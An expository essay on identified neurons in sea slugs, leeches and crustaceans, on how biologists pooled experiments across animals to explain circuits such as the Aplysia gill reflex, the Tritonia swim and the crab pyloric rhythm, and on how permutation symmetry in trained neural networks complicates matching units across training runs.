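# Identified neurons, repeated wiring and the explanation of neural circuits

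## Identified neurons in animals and units in trained networks

An identified neuron is a nerve cell that researchers can tell apart from every other cell in an animal's nervous system and find again in other animals of the same species. Sea slugs, leeches, crabs, insects and roundworms have many such cells, but humans, as far as anyone knows, have none. A standard example is cell R15 of the sea slug *Aplysia*, which lies in a cluster of neurons called the abdominal ganglion and fires in characteristic bursts. A biologist who has recorded from R15 in one slug can find and record from R15 in another.

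Neurons pass signals to one another at contacts called synapses, and a circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out an identifiable function. Explaining a circuit means saying which cells belong to it, how they connect, and how their activity produces a movement or response. Biologists worked out many of the best-understood circuits in invertebrates with identified neurons, mostly by pooling experiments on many animals. How far did those explanations depend on the cells being the same in every animal? The question now also applies to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots. Researchers try to explain circuits in these networks too, but a network trained again from scratch does not have its parts in the same places.

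### Identified neurons, cell types and equivalent cells

The comparative neurobiologist Theodore Bullock gives two conditions for an identifiable neuron in *Revisiting the Concept of Identifiable Neurons* (2000). It must be distinct from every other neuron in the same animal, and it must correspond to an individual neuron in other members of the species. A cell can meet one condition and fail the other. An unusually shaped neuron may stand out in one animal but have no counterpart in another. The bag cells of *Aplysia* form a cluster in every slug, but they are too alike for anyone to match individual cells between animals.

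In practice, biologists relax the definition a little. Most identified neurons come in mirror-image pairs, so a single name covers both the left and the right cell. Some names cover a small group, such as the three "dorsal swim interneurons" on each side of the brain of the sea slug *Tritonia*.

A cell type is a looser unit than an identified neuron. It is a group of neurons that researchers treat as interchangeable, and they find the group again in the next animal, not each individual cell. King, a zoologist who trained in Bullock's laboratory, points to the 2024 map of the fruit fly brain, which has 8,453 cell types among roughly 140,000 neurons. The average is about 17 cells per type, although some types have only one cell on each side of the brain. Interchangeability is a working assumption. *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type*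 reports that neurons of one defined type still differ in their branching and responses.

Bullock wanted a stricter category, "equivalent cells", meaning sets of two, ten or a hundred neurons that match on every criterion, including where their inputs come from and where their outputs go. Two touch neurons with the same shape, chemistry and firing patterns are not equivalent if they serve different patches of skin, even overlapping patches on one finger. By this standard, an identified neuron is an equivalent set with one member. Counting this way, Bullock roughly estimated that there are 3,000 kinds of neuron in *Aplysia*, 20,000 in a lobster and two million in a rat, whereas other authors usually spoke of dozens or hundreds.

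He invited corrections to these numbers. The standard has a problem, though, because with fine enough measurement no two cells are equal on all criteria, and there are as many kinds as neurons. One possible limit comes from the second condition in the definition, under which a difference between two cells counts towards their identity only if it recurs in other animals.

### How the idea spread

Biologists knew of identified neurons for decades before they considered them a general phenomenon. Bullock lists three groups of cases, each of which looked like an oddity.

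Identified neurons include giant neurons, such as the Mauthner cells in the hindbrain of many bony fish and the giant nerve fibres of earthworms, crayfish, shrimp and squid. Others were found in the parasitic roundworm *Ascaris*. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* recounts how the zoologist Richard Goldschmidt reconstructed the *Ascaris* nervous system from serial slices. In a series of monographs that includes *Das Nervensystem von Ascaris lumbricoides und megalocephala* (1909), he counted 162 neurons in the central nervous system, always in the same positions. (*C. elegans* has 302 neurons in all.) In the 1930s and 1940s the physiologist C. A. G. Wiersma showed that each major leg muscle in crabs, crayfish and their relatives receives only two to six motor axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, and that each axon has its own recognisable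 effect on the muscle.

Bullock and Adrian Horridge wrote the large treatise on invertebrate nervous systems that appeared in 1965. Bullock recalls that when it went to press in 1963, hardly anyone had considered that the three groups might be instances of something common.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers began naming cells of ordinary size. Angélique Arvanitaki and Ladislav Tauc were prominent in this work in *Aplysia*, and Gerald Kerkut and others soon did the same in the snail *Helix*. Work on crayfish, locusts, leeches and lobsters followed. King remembers being assigned the neuron R15 when he arrived in Bullock's laboratory as a graduate student in 1970. Dye-filled electrodes were very important because they let a researcher record a cell's activity, then see its whole shape, and link both to one name. Some names also carried over between species. *Homologous vs. homocratic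 neurons* (2023) credits Dmitry Sakharov with tracing single identified neurons, including R15, from one mollusc species to another between 1970 and 1974.

By the late 1970s biologists widely accepted that several major animal groups have a modest set of identifiable neurons, and Bullock ranks this among the major revolutions in neuroscience. In 2000 he still knew of none, apart from giant neurons, in flatworms, spiders, octopuses or vertebrates. *Invertebrate neurophylogeny*, a glossary from 2010, includes flatworms among the groups that have them and adds a few cases in sea squirts and lancelets, so their apparent absence from some groups probably reflected where people had looked.

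### One diagram from many animals

Identified neurons let biologists combine results from many experiments. This was useful because a researcher can record from only a few cells at once with electrodes, and a dissected nervous system does not last long. Bullock attributes the large number of circuits worked out in the following decades to consistent cells that allow "cumulative study of many preparations" (a preparation is an animal or a dissected nervous system set up for recording).

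Suppose three identified neurons, A, B and C, help to drive some movement. The work might go like this.

1. In one animal, the researcher puts electrodes into A and B and makes A fire. B fires shortly afterwards, every time. So A excites B. This result concerns one animal and assumes almost nothing about stereotypy, the degree to which cells and connections are the same across individuals. It assumes only that the names "A" and "B" will pick out cells in other animals as well.

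2. In a second animal, the researcher records from B and C and finds that B inhibits C. Drawing a chain from A through B to C now takes a larger assumption: that A also excites B in the second animal, and that B also inhibited C in the first. Nobody has seen the whole chain in either.

3. In a third animal, the researcher injects current into B so that it cannot fire, and the movement stops. To read this as a break in the chain, one has to assume that the third animal has both connections, that they are strong enough to matter, and that B does the same job there as in the others.

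4. The researcher draws one diagram, and perhaps builds a computer model with the measured strengths. The model brings in the most demanding assumption, that numbers from different animals can sit together in one circuit and still work.

Researchers worked out the swim circuit of *Tritonia* in much this way. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* (Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues, 2022) describes how they recorded from pairs of neurons to establish the direct connections among them, and how a model built from those measurements reproduced the rhythm. The same review cautions that the modeling step is hard because an identified neuron's membrane properties vary between animals in ways that the average describes badly.

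The result also depends on how the researcher recognises B. Finding the same connections in each animal is evidence of repeated wiring if B is identified by its position, colour and shape. But if B is partly defined as the cell that A excites, some of the agreement comes from the definition. This is a real concern, since Bullock writes that by the later 1970s biologists recognised identifiable neurons by their connections and firing properties even more than by position or shape. Tamvacakis and colleagues answer it for sea slugs, where identification is so clear that researchers can still recognise a neuron with an unusual synapse and record the difference as variation instead of mistaking the neuron for another cell.

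Selection is another reason for care, because people study the cells they can find again. Kuo, Szczupak and colleagues (2024), in *Transgenesis enables mapping of segmental ganglia in the leech Helobdella austinensis*, note that technical limits have made it difficult to check stereotypy beyond such landmark neurons. They engineered leeches whose neurons carry a fluorescent label in the nucleus and counted the cells in 48 ganglia from three animals. The counts were lower and more variable than they expected from earlier work on other leech species. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that the landmark cells may be more constant than their neighbours.

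### Four things that may or may not repeat

The steps above depend on different kinds of sameness, four of which are worth distinguishing: whether the cell is present, which cells it connects to, how strong those connections are, and what role the cell plays in behaviour.

An identified neuron's presence is usually its most reliable feature. In flies, descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Researchers had described 223 types of them using light microscopy, and *Comparative connectomics of the descending and ascending neurons* matched all but 3 in brain maps made by electron microscopy. A fly normally has one DPM neuron on each side of the brain, but *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports a fly with two in one hemisphere, found while imaging more than 6,000 brains. In sea spiders, *Serotonin-immunoreactivity in the ventral nerve cord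 of Pycnogonida* reports that some identified neurons are strictly constant, while others vary in number between specimens.

A neuron's partners are harder to check than its presence, because its branches can go somewhere unusual. The fly researchers who found the extra DPM neuron also saw a neuron whose axon had crossed to the wrong side of the brain but still reached the correct target area. *Neuropilar Projections of the Anterior Gastric Receptor Neuron in the Stomatogastric Ganglion* reports that an identified sensory neuron in the Jonah crab always sends projections into the ganglion that controls the stomach, but that the length, order and shape of its branches there differ widely between animals. The projections surprised the team, because biologists had studied the ganglion's wiring for decades. Branching is only indirect evidence about partners, since neurons with differently shaped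 branches can connect to the same cells.

Synaptic strength varies more than wiring does. In the leech, a small circuit of identified neurons times the heartbeat, and its firing pattern is recognisable in every animal but a little different in each. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* proposes that these differences come mainly from the strengths of the synapses and less from the cells' own electrical properties. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* notes that even the left and right copies of a heartbeat neuron differ in synaptic strength.

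A cell's role in behaviour can change while everything else about the circuit looks the same. Tamvacakis and colleagues describe more than 50 neurons in the slug *Tritonia* that follow the swim rhythm, including some that take part in one cycle and drop out of the next within a single animal. Differences in synaptic strength may also have no effect on a cell's role until the circuit is damaged. One inhibitory synapse in the swim circuit is stronger in some slugs than in others, but all of them swim normally. After researchers cut a nerve tract that links the two sides of the brain, about half the slugs could no longer swim, and whether a slug still could depended on the strength of that synapse.

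So a circuit could have the same cells in every animal but different synaptic strengths. Bullock suggested that this variation might even be useful to researchers, because properties that vary freely between specimens are probably less important to the function and a modeller could leave them out. The *Tritonia* synapse shows the limit of that rule, since its strength was unimportant only while the nervous system was intact.

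### Units, weights and random seeds

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it. It turns one list of numbers (say, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (a score for each possible label), and it does so in layers. A layer consists of units, each a much simplified counterpart of a neuron. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The outcome is the unit's activation. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) writes the rule for a whole layer in one line:

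$$h^{l} = \sigma\left(W^{l} h^{l-1} + b^{l}\right)$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the list of activations from the previous layer, $W^{l}$ is the table of weights, $b^{l}$ is the list of biases and $\sigma$ is the fixed function.

Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. A training run is the training of one network from start to finish. Two runs with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) and the same data, but different seeds, are this field's closest equivalent to two animals of one species.

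In a trained network, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge at some place in an image. The network sometimes represents a feature with a single unit and sometimes with a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of many units. A circuit, as in animals, is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable function. Some researchers claim that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits, a claim known as universality.

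### Swapping two units

To test such a claim one has to know which unit in one run to compare with which unit in another, and the numbering of the units is no help. A very small network is enough to show why. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, one output, $y$, and between them two hidden units, so named because they belong to neither the input nor the output. Call it network P:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \quad y = 2h_1 + 5h_2$$

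For the inputs 4 and 1, the hidden activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 6. For the inputs 1 and 4, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 15.

Now exchange the two hidden units, each with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and call the result network Q:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \quad y = 5h_1 + 2h_2$$

The inputs 4 and 1 now give activations of 0 and 3, and the output is again 6. The inputs 1 and 4 again give 15. P and Q agree on every possible input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The general statement, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives it for a hidden layer of any width $N$ and any reordering $\pi$, is

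$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\left(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x + b_{\pi(j)}\right) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma\left(w_j^{\top}x + b_j\right)$$

where $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $j$. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function. The input and output layers stay out of it, as *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) explains, because reordering them would change what the network computes.

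Someone who compared P and Q number by number would conclude that they had nothing in common. Unit 1 in P is active exactly when unit 1 in Q is silent. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes every incoming weight zero, and the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

The remedy is matching, or pairing the components of two networks by similarity. One common way is to run the same inputs through both networks, record the activations, and pair the units whose activations rise and fall together. Unit 1 of P then goes with unit 2 of Q, and the two agree perfectly. Activations are often a safer guide than weights, because doubling the incoming weights of this kind of unit and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output.

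Networks trained on the same data from different starting weights end up with very different lists of weights but compute similar functions. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggests that many of these networks may be close once their units are reordered. That finding is about particular networks, and permutation symmetry does not guarantee it. P and Q are the same network by construction, but networks from two real training runs may each contain units with no counterpart in the other. A matching procedure will find a best partner even for those units, so the quality of a match has to be judged against chance.

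Units in a hidden layer also have no identifying feature comparable to the position or colour of a sea slug neuron. Researchers recognise a unit by its activations or weights, which are the same properties they are testing for repetition across networks. Neurobiologists who recognise a cell by its connections face a similar problem.

### Two questions for every case

In one respect, networks are much easier to work with than animals. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, read every activation, and switch a unit off and on again. All four steps of the A, B and C experiment, which used three animals, can be done on a single network, so the strengths in the diagram all come from the same individual.

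Repeated wiring let neurobiologists combine experiments on different animals and gave them reason to expect the finished diagram to hold for animals they had not examined. In trained networks, researchers can sometimes do without repeated wiring for the first purpose but still need it for the second, so it makes sense to ask two separate questions about each circuit. The first is whether researchers had to find the same component again, in another animal or another training run, to get their result. The second is whether the result holds for other individuals and, if so, whether it holds for the components, their partners, the strengths of their connections, or only the role they play.

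## The gill reflex and escape swim of sea slugs

*Aplysia* breathes through a gill on its back, next to a fleshy spout called the siphon. When something touches the siphon, the slug pulls both in. Eric Kandel and his colleagues chose this gill-withdrawal reflex in the 1960s to look for the physical basis of learning, because the reflex changes with experience. After repeated harmless touches, the slug responds less and less, a simple form of learning called habituation. Their explanation depended heavily on identified neurons at some steps and hardly at all at others.

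### A map of the abdominal ganglion

The neurons that drive the reflex lie in the abdominal ganglion, which has about 1,000 cells. *A Morphological and Functional Study on a Cluster of Identifiable Neurosecretory Cells*, by Coggeshall, Kandel and colleagues, notes that the ganglion was already useful for biophysics and pharmacology because some of its cells are very large. Much of that work requires a large cell, though not necessarily the same one each time, but tracing a reflex requires a map of the ganglion so that the same cells can be found again.

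*Morphological and functional properties of identified cells in the abdominal ganglion* (Frazier, Kandel, Kupfermann and colleagues, 1967) provided a map of these cells. Each cell's name combines a letter for the side of the ganglion with a number for the cell, so L7 is on the left and R15 on the right. Clusters of similar cells have a second letter instead of a number, as in LE, the left E cluster. *Direct and common connections among identified neurons in Aplysia* (Kandel, Frazier and colleagues, 1967) followed directly and covered the synapses between named cells. The map was also useful for a second species, as Blankenship and Coggeshall showed in *The abdominal ganglion of Aplysia brasiliana*. They found that its neurons were quite similar in position, shape and physiology, including their synaptic connections.

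### Tracing habituation to a synapse

Kupfermann, Pinsker and colleagues, in *Central and peripheral control of gill movements in aplysia*, showed that a touch on the gill itself makes only the touched part contract, whereas a weak or moderate touch on the mantle (the fold of skin around the gill) makes the gill contract as part of a wider withdrawal. Pathways through the abdominal ganglion were necessary and sufficient for the wider withdrawal. The paper also showed that the neuron L7 connects directly with gill muscle and is therefore a motor neuron.

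Kandel's group published three linked papers on habituation in *Science* in 1970. The first reported that the reflex shrank over repeated touches, recovered with rest, and came back at once after a strong stimulus elsewhere on the body. For the second, the group placed electrodes in the gill's motor neurons in partly dissected slugs. As the reflex weakened, so did the excitation reaching the motor neurons. The gill muscle and the touch receptors in the skin worked as before, so the change had to be somewhere in the ganglion.

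The third paper narrowed the search to a single connection. The researchers removed the ganglion with a piece of skin attached and recorded simultaneously from a touch-sensitive neuron and an identified gill motor neuron. Each spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal) in the sensory cell produced a small voltage change in the motor neuron. This change shrank when the sensory cell fired repeatedly and grew again after strong stimulation of another pathway. *Decline in the Recovery from Synaptic Depression in Heavier Aplysia* (2015) summarizes later work that attributed the shrinking to the sensory cell releasing less transmitter. Habituation therefore needed no special memory cells, because the reflex pathway itself could store the memory as a weakened synapse.

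The group could see the weakening in a single slug because both cells were in the same dish. To connect it to the behavior, they had to combine results from different animals. They measured the reflex in some, the incoming excitation in others and the single synapse in a third set, in which there was no gill left to move. The reason to think that the synapse had anything to do with the gill was that the motor neuron was an identified cell that had moved the gill in other slugs, so this step required finding the same cell again.

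Finding the same individual neuron in each slug mattered less on the sensory side. The LE cluster contains about two dozen similar cells, each serving its own patch of siphon skin, and an experimenter records from whichever one responds. Identifying the cell type was enough to show that LE synapses weaken with use, but not to show how many LE cells fire when something touches a slug or how much of the motor neuron's excitation comes from them.

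Those quantities became important because researchers soon treated the circuit as a model of the whole reflex. Leonard and Edstrom (2004) call this the Kupfermann–Kandel model, in which direct, parallel connections from the LE cluster to six gill motor neurons adequately explain the response. They credit the model with making clear, falsifiable predictions, including that the LE cells should supply most of the excitation that reaches the motor neurons when the siphon is touched.

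### Hundreds of active neurons

With a voltage-sensitive dye, researchers can record from many more neurons in a ganglion at once than with electrodes. The dye sits in the neurons' membranes and absorbs a different amount of light when the membrane voltage changes, so a grid of light detectors over the ganglion can pick up the neurons' spikes.

Zecevic, Wu and colleagues (1989), in *Hundreds of neurons in the Aplysia abdominal ganglion are active*, combined dye and electrode recordings while they touched the siphon lightly. They detected spikes in up to 150 neurons. Correcting for the many cells this method misses raised the estimate to 300 or 400 of the ganglion's 1,000 neurons. The number of active neurons changed a great deal as the reflex habituated. Later dye recordings that included other ganglia suggested that one light touch affects about 220 neurons in the abdominal ganglion, 110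 in the pleural ganglia and 650 in the pedal ganglia.

In *Science* in 1994, Wu, Cohen and Falk compared the reflex with two other gill movements, regular pumping and small spontaneous contractions, and found a large overlap among the neurons active in each. They proposed that one large network produces all three by changing its activity, and that the ganglion has no small circuit dedicated to the reflex. On that view, the six motor neurons and the LE cluster were only the part of the network that researchers happened to have recorded from.

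An active neuron does not necessarily cause the movement, though. A touch to the siphon also moves the siphon and mantle, and some neurons may only be signaling the touch. *Distributed and partially separate pools of neurons* (Zochowski, 2000) compared the spikes of individual neurons with the movement of the gill. Four populations accounted for about half of the active neurons, and one of them responded to the start and end of the stimulus. The partially separate pools were associated with two different components of the movement. This is compatible with a distributed network, but not with one in which every neuron contributes to every part of the response.

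The dye method also has the opposite weakness to the electrode method, because it records many neurons without identifying them individually. In *Nonuniform expression of habituation in the activity of distinct classes of neurons*, Falk, Wu and colleagues (1993) estimated that it covered 30–50% of the ganglion. They sorted the recorded cells into classes by their activity and found that habituation was uneven across the classes. But another researcher can't tell from a cell's class which cell to put an electrode in. To test whether one of the extra neurons matters, someone has to silence it or make it fire, preferably in more than one slug, and this is easier if the cell can be found again.

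### How much of the reflex the LE cells carry

*The synapse between LE sensory neurons and gill motoneurons* (1997) gave the original model its sharpest test by using the dye method to count how many LE cells responded to a light touch. In five preparations, the median was five cells, with a median of 1.6 spikes per cell, or roughly eight spikes in all. The researchers then compared the voltage change that LE spikes produce in the motor neurons with the change that a light touch produces, and estimated that the LE cells contributed about 5% of the response to touch. Recordings from the siphon nerve revealed other neurons that responded sooner and to weaker touches, and these may have provided much of the rest. The paper concluded that the result casts doubt on using the synapse as a model of the behavior.

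The 5% estimate comes from only five preparations and multiplies several uncertain quantities, but the error would have to be very large for the true share to be most of the response.

Kandel's group reached a partly similar result the same year. In *A simplified preparation for relating cellular events to behavior*, Frost, Kaplan and colleagues (1997) recorded from LE cells and motor neurons while applying the siphon stimulus used in their behavioral experiments. They judged the LE contribution to be "substantial", but also found signs of unidentified sensory neurons with lower thresholds and shorter delays. Antonov, Kandel and Hawkins estimated in 1999 that direct connections from LE cells to siphon motor neurons account for about one third of a related response, in which the siphon flares.

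These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different stimuli and measured different responses. *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia* (2014) describes the LE cells and the lower-threshold neurons as parallel pathways from the siphon, whose relative contributions depend on how strongly a stimulus activates the LE cells. The way the siphon is held may also matter. *Mechanosensory Neurons Innervating Aplysia Siphon Encode Noxious Stimuli and Display Nociceptive Sensitization* (Illich and Walters, 1997) notes that the systematic tests of LE cells had used a tightly pinned siphon, and that little was known about their responses when the siphon was free to move. The study found that the cells signal noxious stimuli. If so, LE cells might well dominate the response to a hard pinch and contribute very little to the response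 to a light touch.

Defenders of this account of habituation can fairly say that the synaptic finding doesn't depend on having the complete circuit. LE synapses weaken with repeated firing even when a sensory neuron and a motor neuron are grown together in a dish, with no other pathway present. Frost and colleagues also tested the missing pathway indirectly by moving water over the siphon, which excites the motor neuron without making the LE cells fire. The resulting signals weakened and recovered much as the LE signals did, so what was learned from the LE synapse may also apply to the neurons that nobody had identified.

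The motor side of the model has held up better than the sensory side. In a companion paper, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (1997) estimated that about 84% of the gill movement in their preparation runs through a single identified motor neuron, LDG1. They argued from such results that the circuit is not highly distributed and that a limited number of neurons matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the dye recordings. However, the result comes from a simplified preparation, which lacks some of the other routes by which the animal could produce the movement.

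In the 1980s other researchers tracked synaptic strength and gill movement together during learning, using a preparation that kept the siphon, mantle and gill attached. They found that changes at the sensory-to-motor synapse were neither necessary nor sufficient for changes in the reflex. Overall, the evidence supports weakening at sensory synapses as one mechanism of habituation, probably an important one, but it doesn't support the claim that the LE cells and six motor neurons explain the response to a light touch.

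The model lacked a major input from sensory neurons, which were harder to re-identify from animal to animal than motor neurons. The motor neurons were individually identified, and researchers could show that one of them produced most of the movement. The LE cells were the sensory neurons that researchers knew how to find, and for a while researchers treated them as representative of all the siphon's sensory neurons. Identifying neurons made it possible to study the circuit but did not reveal the missing input.

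### A cut nerve and the *Tritonia* swim

Researchers largely agreed on the core circuit for the escape swim of *Tritonia*, but did not know how much it differs from slug to slug. When a predatory sea star attacks, the slug swims away by bending its whole body up and down for about a minute. The rhythm comes from a central pattern generator, a circuit that can produce rhythmic activity without rhythmic input. It consists of the dorsal swim interneurons and, on each side of the brain, one C2 cell and one ventral swim interneuron (VSI). C2 has to excite VSI for the swim to continue. A brain isolated in a dish still produces the rhythm when researchers stimulate a nerve, so they can count bursts of spikes in VSI instead of body bends.

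Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, cut the pedal commissure, a nerve tract between the two sides of the brain, in 11 slugs. They performed a sham operation on another 11, exposing the tract but leaving it whole. Each slug swam in response to a squirt of concentrated salt solution in three tests before surgery and one about two hours after. The person counting the body bends did not know which slugs had the cut.

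The two groups swam similarly before surgery. Afterwards, the cut slugs swam worse on average and differed much more from one another. One didn't swim, while another made five bends, compared with six by its sham-operated partner. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) tripled in the cut group, from 0.21 to 0.64, and barely changed in the sham group. A lower mean would raise this ratio by itself, but the variances also differed between the groups in a separate test.

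The same thing happened in isolated brains. In 34 of them, the team either cut the commissure or blocked its spikes with a toxin, and the coefficient of variation for the number of VSI bursts rose from 0.16 to 0.47. Of two brains that had each produced six bursts before, one now produced two and the other five.

VSI is unusual in that its spikes can start at either end of its axon, near the cell body or on the far side of the brain. The axon runs through the commissure, so cutting the commissure removes the far end, and the swim then depends on whether C2 can make the near end fire. C2 recruits other neurons that excite VSI, but it also inhibits VSI through a direct synapse. Where the direct inhibition is strong, the near end does not fire and the swim stops early.

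Several measurements fit this explanation. The team isolated the direct synapse by bathing the brain in a saline that keeps most other neurons from firing. Across 26 preparations, stronger inhibition from C2 went with a greater loss of bursts ($R^2$ = 0.44), so measurement error and other differences between the slugs must account for more than half of the variation in impairment. With the commissure intact, the number of spikes that C2 could evoke in VSI ranged from 0 to 58 between animals and had no detectable relation to the number of bursts in the swim. Of 69 animals recorded before the commissure was disconnected, 17 had VSI spikes that started only at the far end, 5 only at the near end, and 47 at both. The animals with only near-end spikes lost significantly fewer bursts than those with only far-end spikes.

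### Adding and subtracting a synapse

Correlations like these could reflect some third property that differs between slugs. So the team changed the strength of the synapse in the same animal, with a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer reads the voltage of C2, works out the current that a synapse would pass, and injects it into VSI as the swim goes on. Sakurai and colleagues calculated the current as

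$$I_{\text{syn}} = g_{\text{syn}}\, S(t)\,\left(V_{\text{syn}} - V_{\text{post}}\right)$$

Here $g_{\text{syn}}$ is the maximum conductance, which sets the strength of the artificial synapse. $S(t)$ is its activation, which rises when C2 fires and then decays. $V_{\text{syn}}$ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the cell, set at −80 millivolts, and $V_{\text{post}}$ is the resting voltage of VSI. A positive $g_{\text{syn}}$ adds inhibition, while a negative one cancels some of the slug's existing inhibition.

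| Commissure | Inhibition added | Inhibition subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | No significant change in VSI bursts (18 preparations) | About 27% more bursts (9 preparations) |
| Disconnected | Loss of bursts deepened from about 25% to 58% (20 preparations) | Bursts returned to near their original number (19 preparations) |

The lower row shows that the strength of this synapse can by itself make a brain more or less vulnerable to the cut. The upper row supports the idea of a hidden difference in only one direction, since adding inhibition had no effect on the intact circuit but removing it lengthened the swim. The manipulation was also somewhat artificial, because the current entered at the cell body rather than at the real synapses, and it reached only one of the two VSIs.

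A diagram of the swim circuit based on data pooled from many slugs would therefore describe the normal swim correctly but would not predict what a given slug does after the cut.

### Measuring a difference between animals

Sakurai and colleagues could compare the strength of the synapse from C2 to VSI between slugs only because the cells themselves vary little, so they could find both in each animal. They recognized the cells by their position, color, axon path, activity and connections. The last two criteria overlap with what the study measured, but they concern whether a pattern or connection is present, while the finding concerns how strong one connection is.

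A simple sum shows what a named cell adds. Suppose a researcher measures one synapse in each of many animals, and that the sources of variation are independent. The variance of the results is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{animal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{cell}} + \sigma^2_{\text{time}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}$$

The terms on the right stand for differences between animals, between the cells the researcher happened to pick, between times in one animal's life, and between repeated readings of the same thing. The second term disappears for an identified neuron, apart from any difference between the left and right copies, but remains for the LE cluster. If an LE synapse is weaker in one *Aplysia* than in another, the slugs may differ, or the electrode may have gone into a different member of the cluster. Recording from many LE cells in each slug would distinguish these possibilities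 but take far more work.

The third term is harder to remove, and Tamvacakis and colleagues warn that changes over time can be mistaken for differences between individuals. Serotonin, a signaling chemical, strengthened the synapses of VSI in some *Tritonia* and weakened them in others. This looked like individual variation for almost six years, until researchers found that the effect depended on how much VSI had fired beforehand.

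In another sea slug, *Pleurobranchaea*, fewer than 30% of the animals swim on any one day when strongly provoked, and the same animal may swim on one day and not on another. *Pleurobranchaea* has a counterpart of C2, called A1, and researchers removed that single cell from slugs that had swum and slugs that hadn't. A1 had active genes for two serotonin receptors in the swimmers, but the researchers detected no active serotonin receptor genes in A1 from the others. A sample of mixed brain tissue could easily have hidden this difference, because other neurons may use the same genes.

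The cause of the difference in *Tritonia* is still unknown. Sakurai and colleagues suggest that earlier experience could have set the synapse's strength, that the strength could drift over time, or that the slugs, which came from the wild, could differ genetically. The experiments show that the strengths differed when the commissure was cut, but not whether a slug with strong inhibition on one day would still have it a week later.

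## The stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters

The strength of a single synapse made some *Tritonia* vulnerable to a nerve cut. Biologists have been able to ask how many such quantities differ between animals by studying the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons (26 or 27 in the Jonah crab) that drives the stomach muscles. These animals chew their food after swallowing it. Three teeth in a chamber called the gastric mill grind the food, and another chamber, the pylorus, filters the result by repeatedly squeezing and widening. The pylorus has its own rhythm, called the pyloric rhythm, and most of the research on differences between animals concerns it.

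*Modulation of circuits underlying rhythmic behaviors* (Selverston, 1995) reports that the ganglion keeps working in a dish. Researchers dissect it off the stomach wall with its nerves attached, and it survives in saline for many hours. They identify a cell by matching its spikes with spikes in a nerve that leads to a known muscle, and they find its connections by stimulating it while recording from the others. Selverston counts 14 neurons in the pyloric circuit, 13 of them motor neurons, so most of the cells that produce the rhythm also move the stomach.

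Researchers can identify a cell by the muscle it controls, independently of its connections inside the ganglion. Position would be a worse guide. In *Sloppy morphological tuning in identified neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion*, Otopalik, Goeritz and colleagues (2017) found the cell bodies of four named types in different places in different crabs. Researchers also recognise these neurons by their characteristic voltage traces and the rhythm they take part in, so some of the similarity between animals comes from how the cell types are defined.

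### Three bursts in a fixed order

The pyloric rhythm has three phases, which always come in the same order. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) reports the timings below, which are averages from 99 American lobsters.

1. The anterior burster neuron (AB) fires in bursts without any rhythmic input. Electrical junctions join it to the two pyloric dilator neurons (PD), so the three cells burst together as a pacemaker. Their burst lasts about 0.6 seconds of a 1.5-second cycle.

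2. During the burst, AB and PD inhibit the single lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and the five to eight pyloric neurons (PY). LP and PY fall silent.

3. The burst ends, and with it the inhibition. LP and PY both show post-inhibitory rebound, meaning that they fire a burst on release from inhibition. LP recovers first, about 0.8 seconds into the cycle.

4. PY starts about a third of a second after LP. It inhibits LP, which stops soon afterwards.

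5. The pacemaker bursts again and silences PY.

LP fires before PY partly because the two receive different kinds of inhibition. AB releases glutamate, which inhibits briefly, and PD releases acetylcholine, whose effect lasts longer. LP receives mainly the brief inhibition and PY mainly the longer-lasting inhibition. PY also rebounds more slowly. Prinz and colleagues found support for this explanation in computer models of the circuit. PY fired before LP in models that gave LP strong long-lasting inhibition and PY fairly strong brief inhibition.

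### Selverston's doubts

Selverston and his colleagues had worked out the connections in this ganglion by 1976. But in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, Selverston (1980) doubted that the techniques of the time would ever give a complete understanding of any but the simplest central pattern generators. His main complaint was that nobody could find and characterise all the interneurons in a typical one. He also thought the data were rarely good enough to test a model, so researchers fell back on ad hoc explanations that usually turned out to be wrong. He wanted them to identify every cell, specify every connection, and then analyse how the synapses behave, since a synapse's effect is often not proportional to its input.

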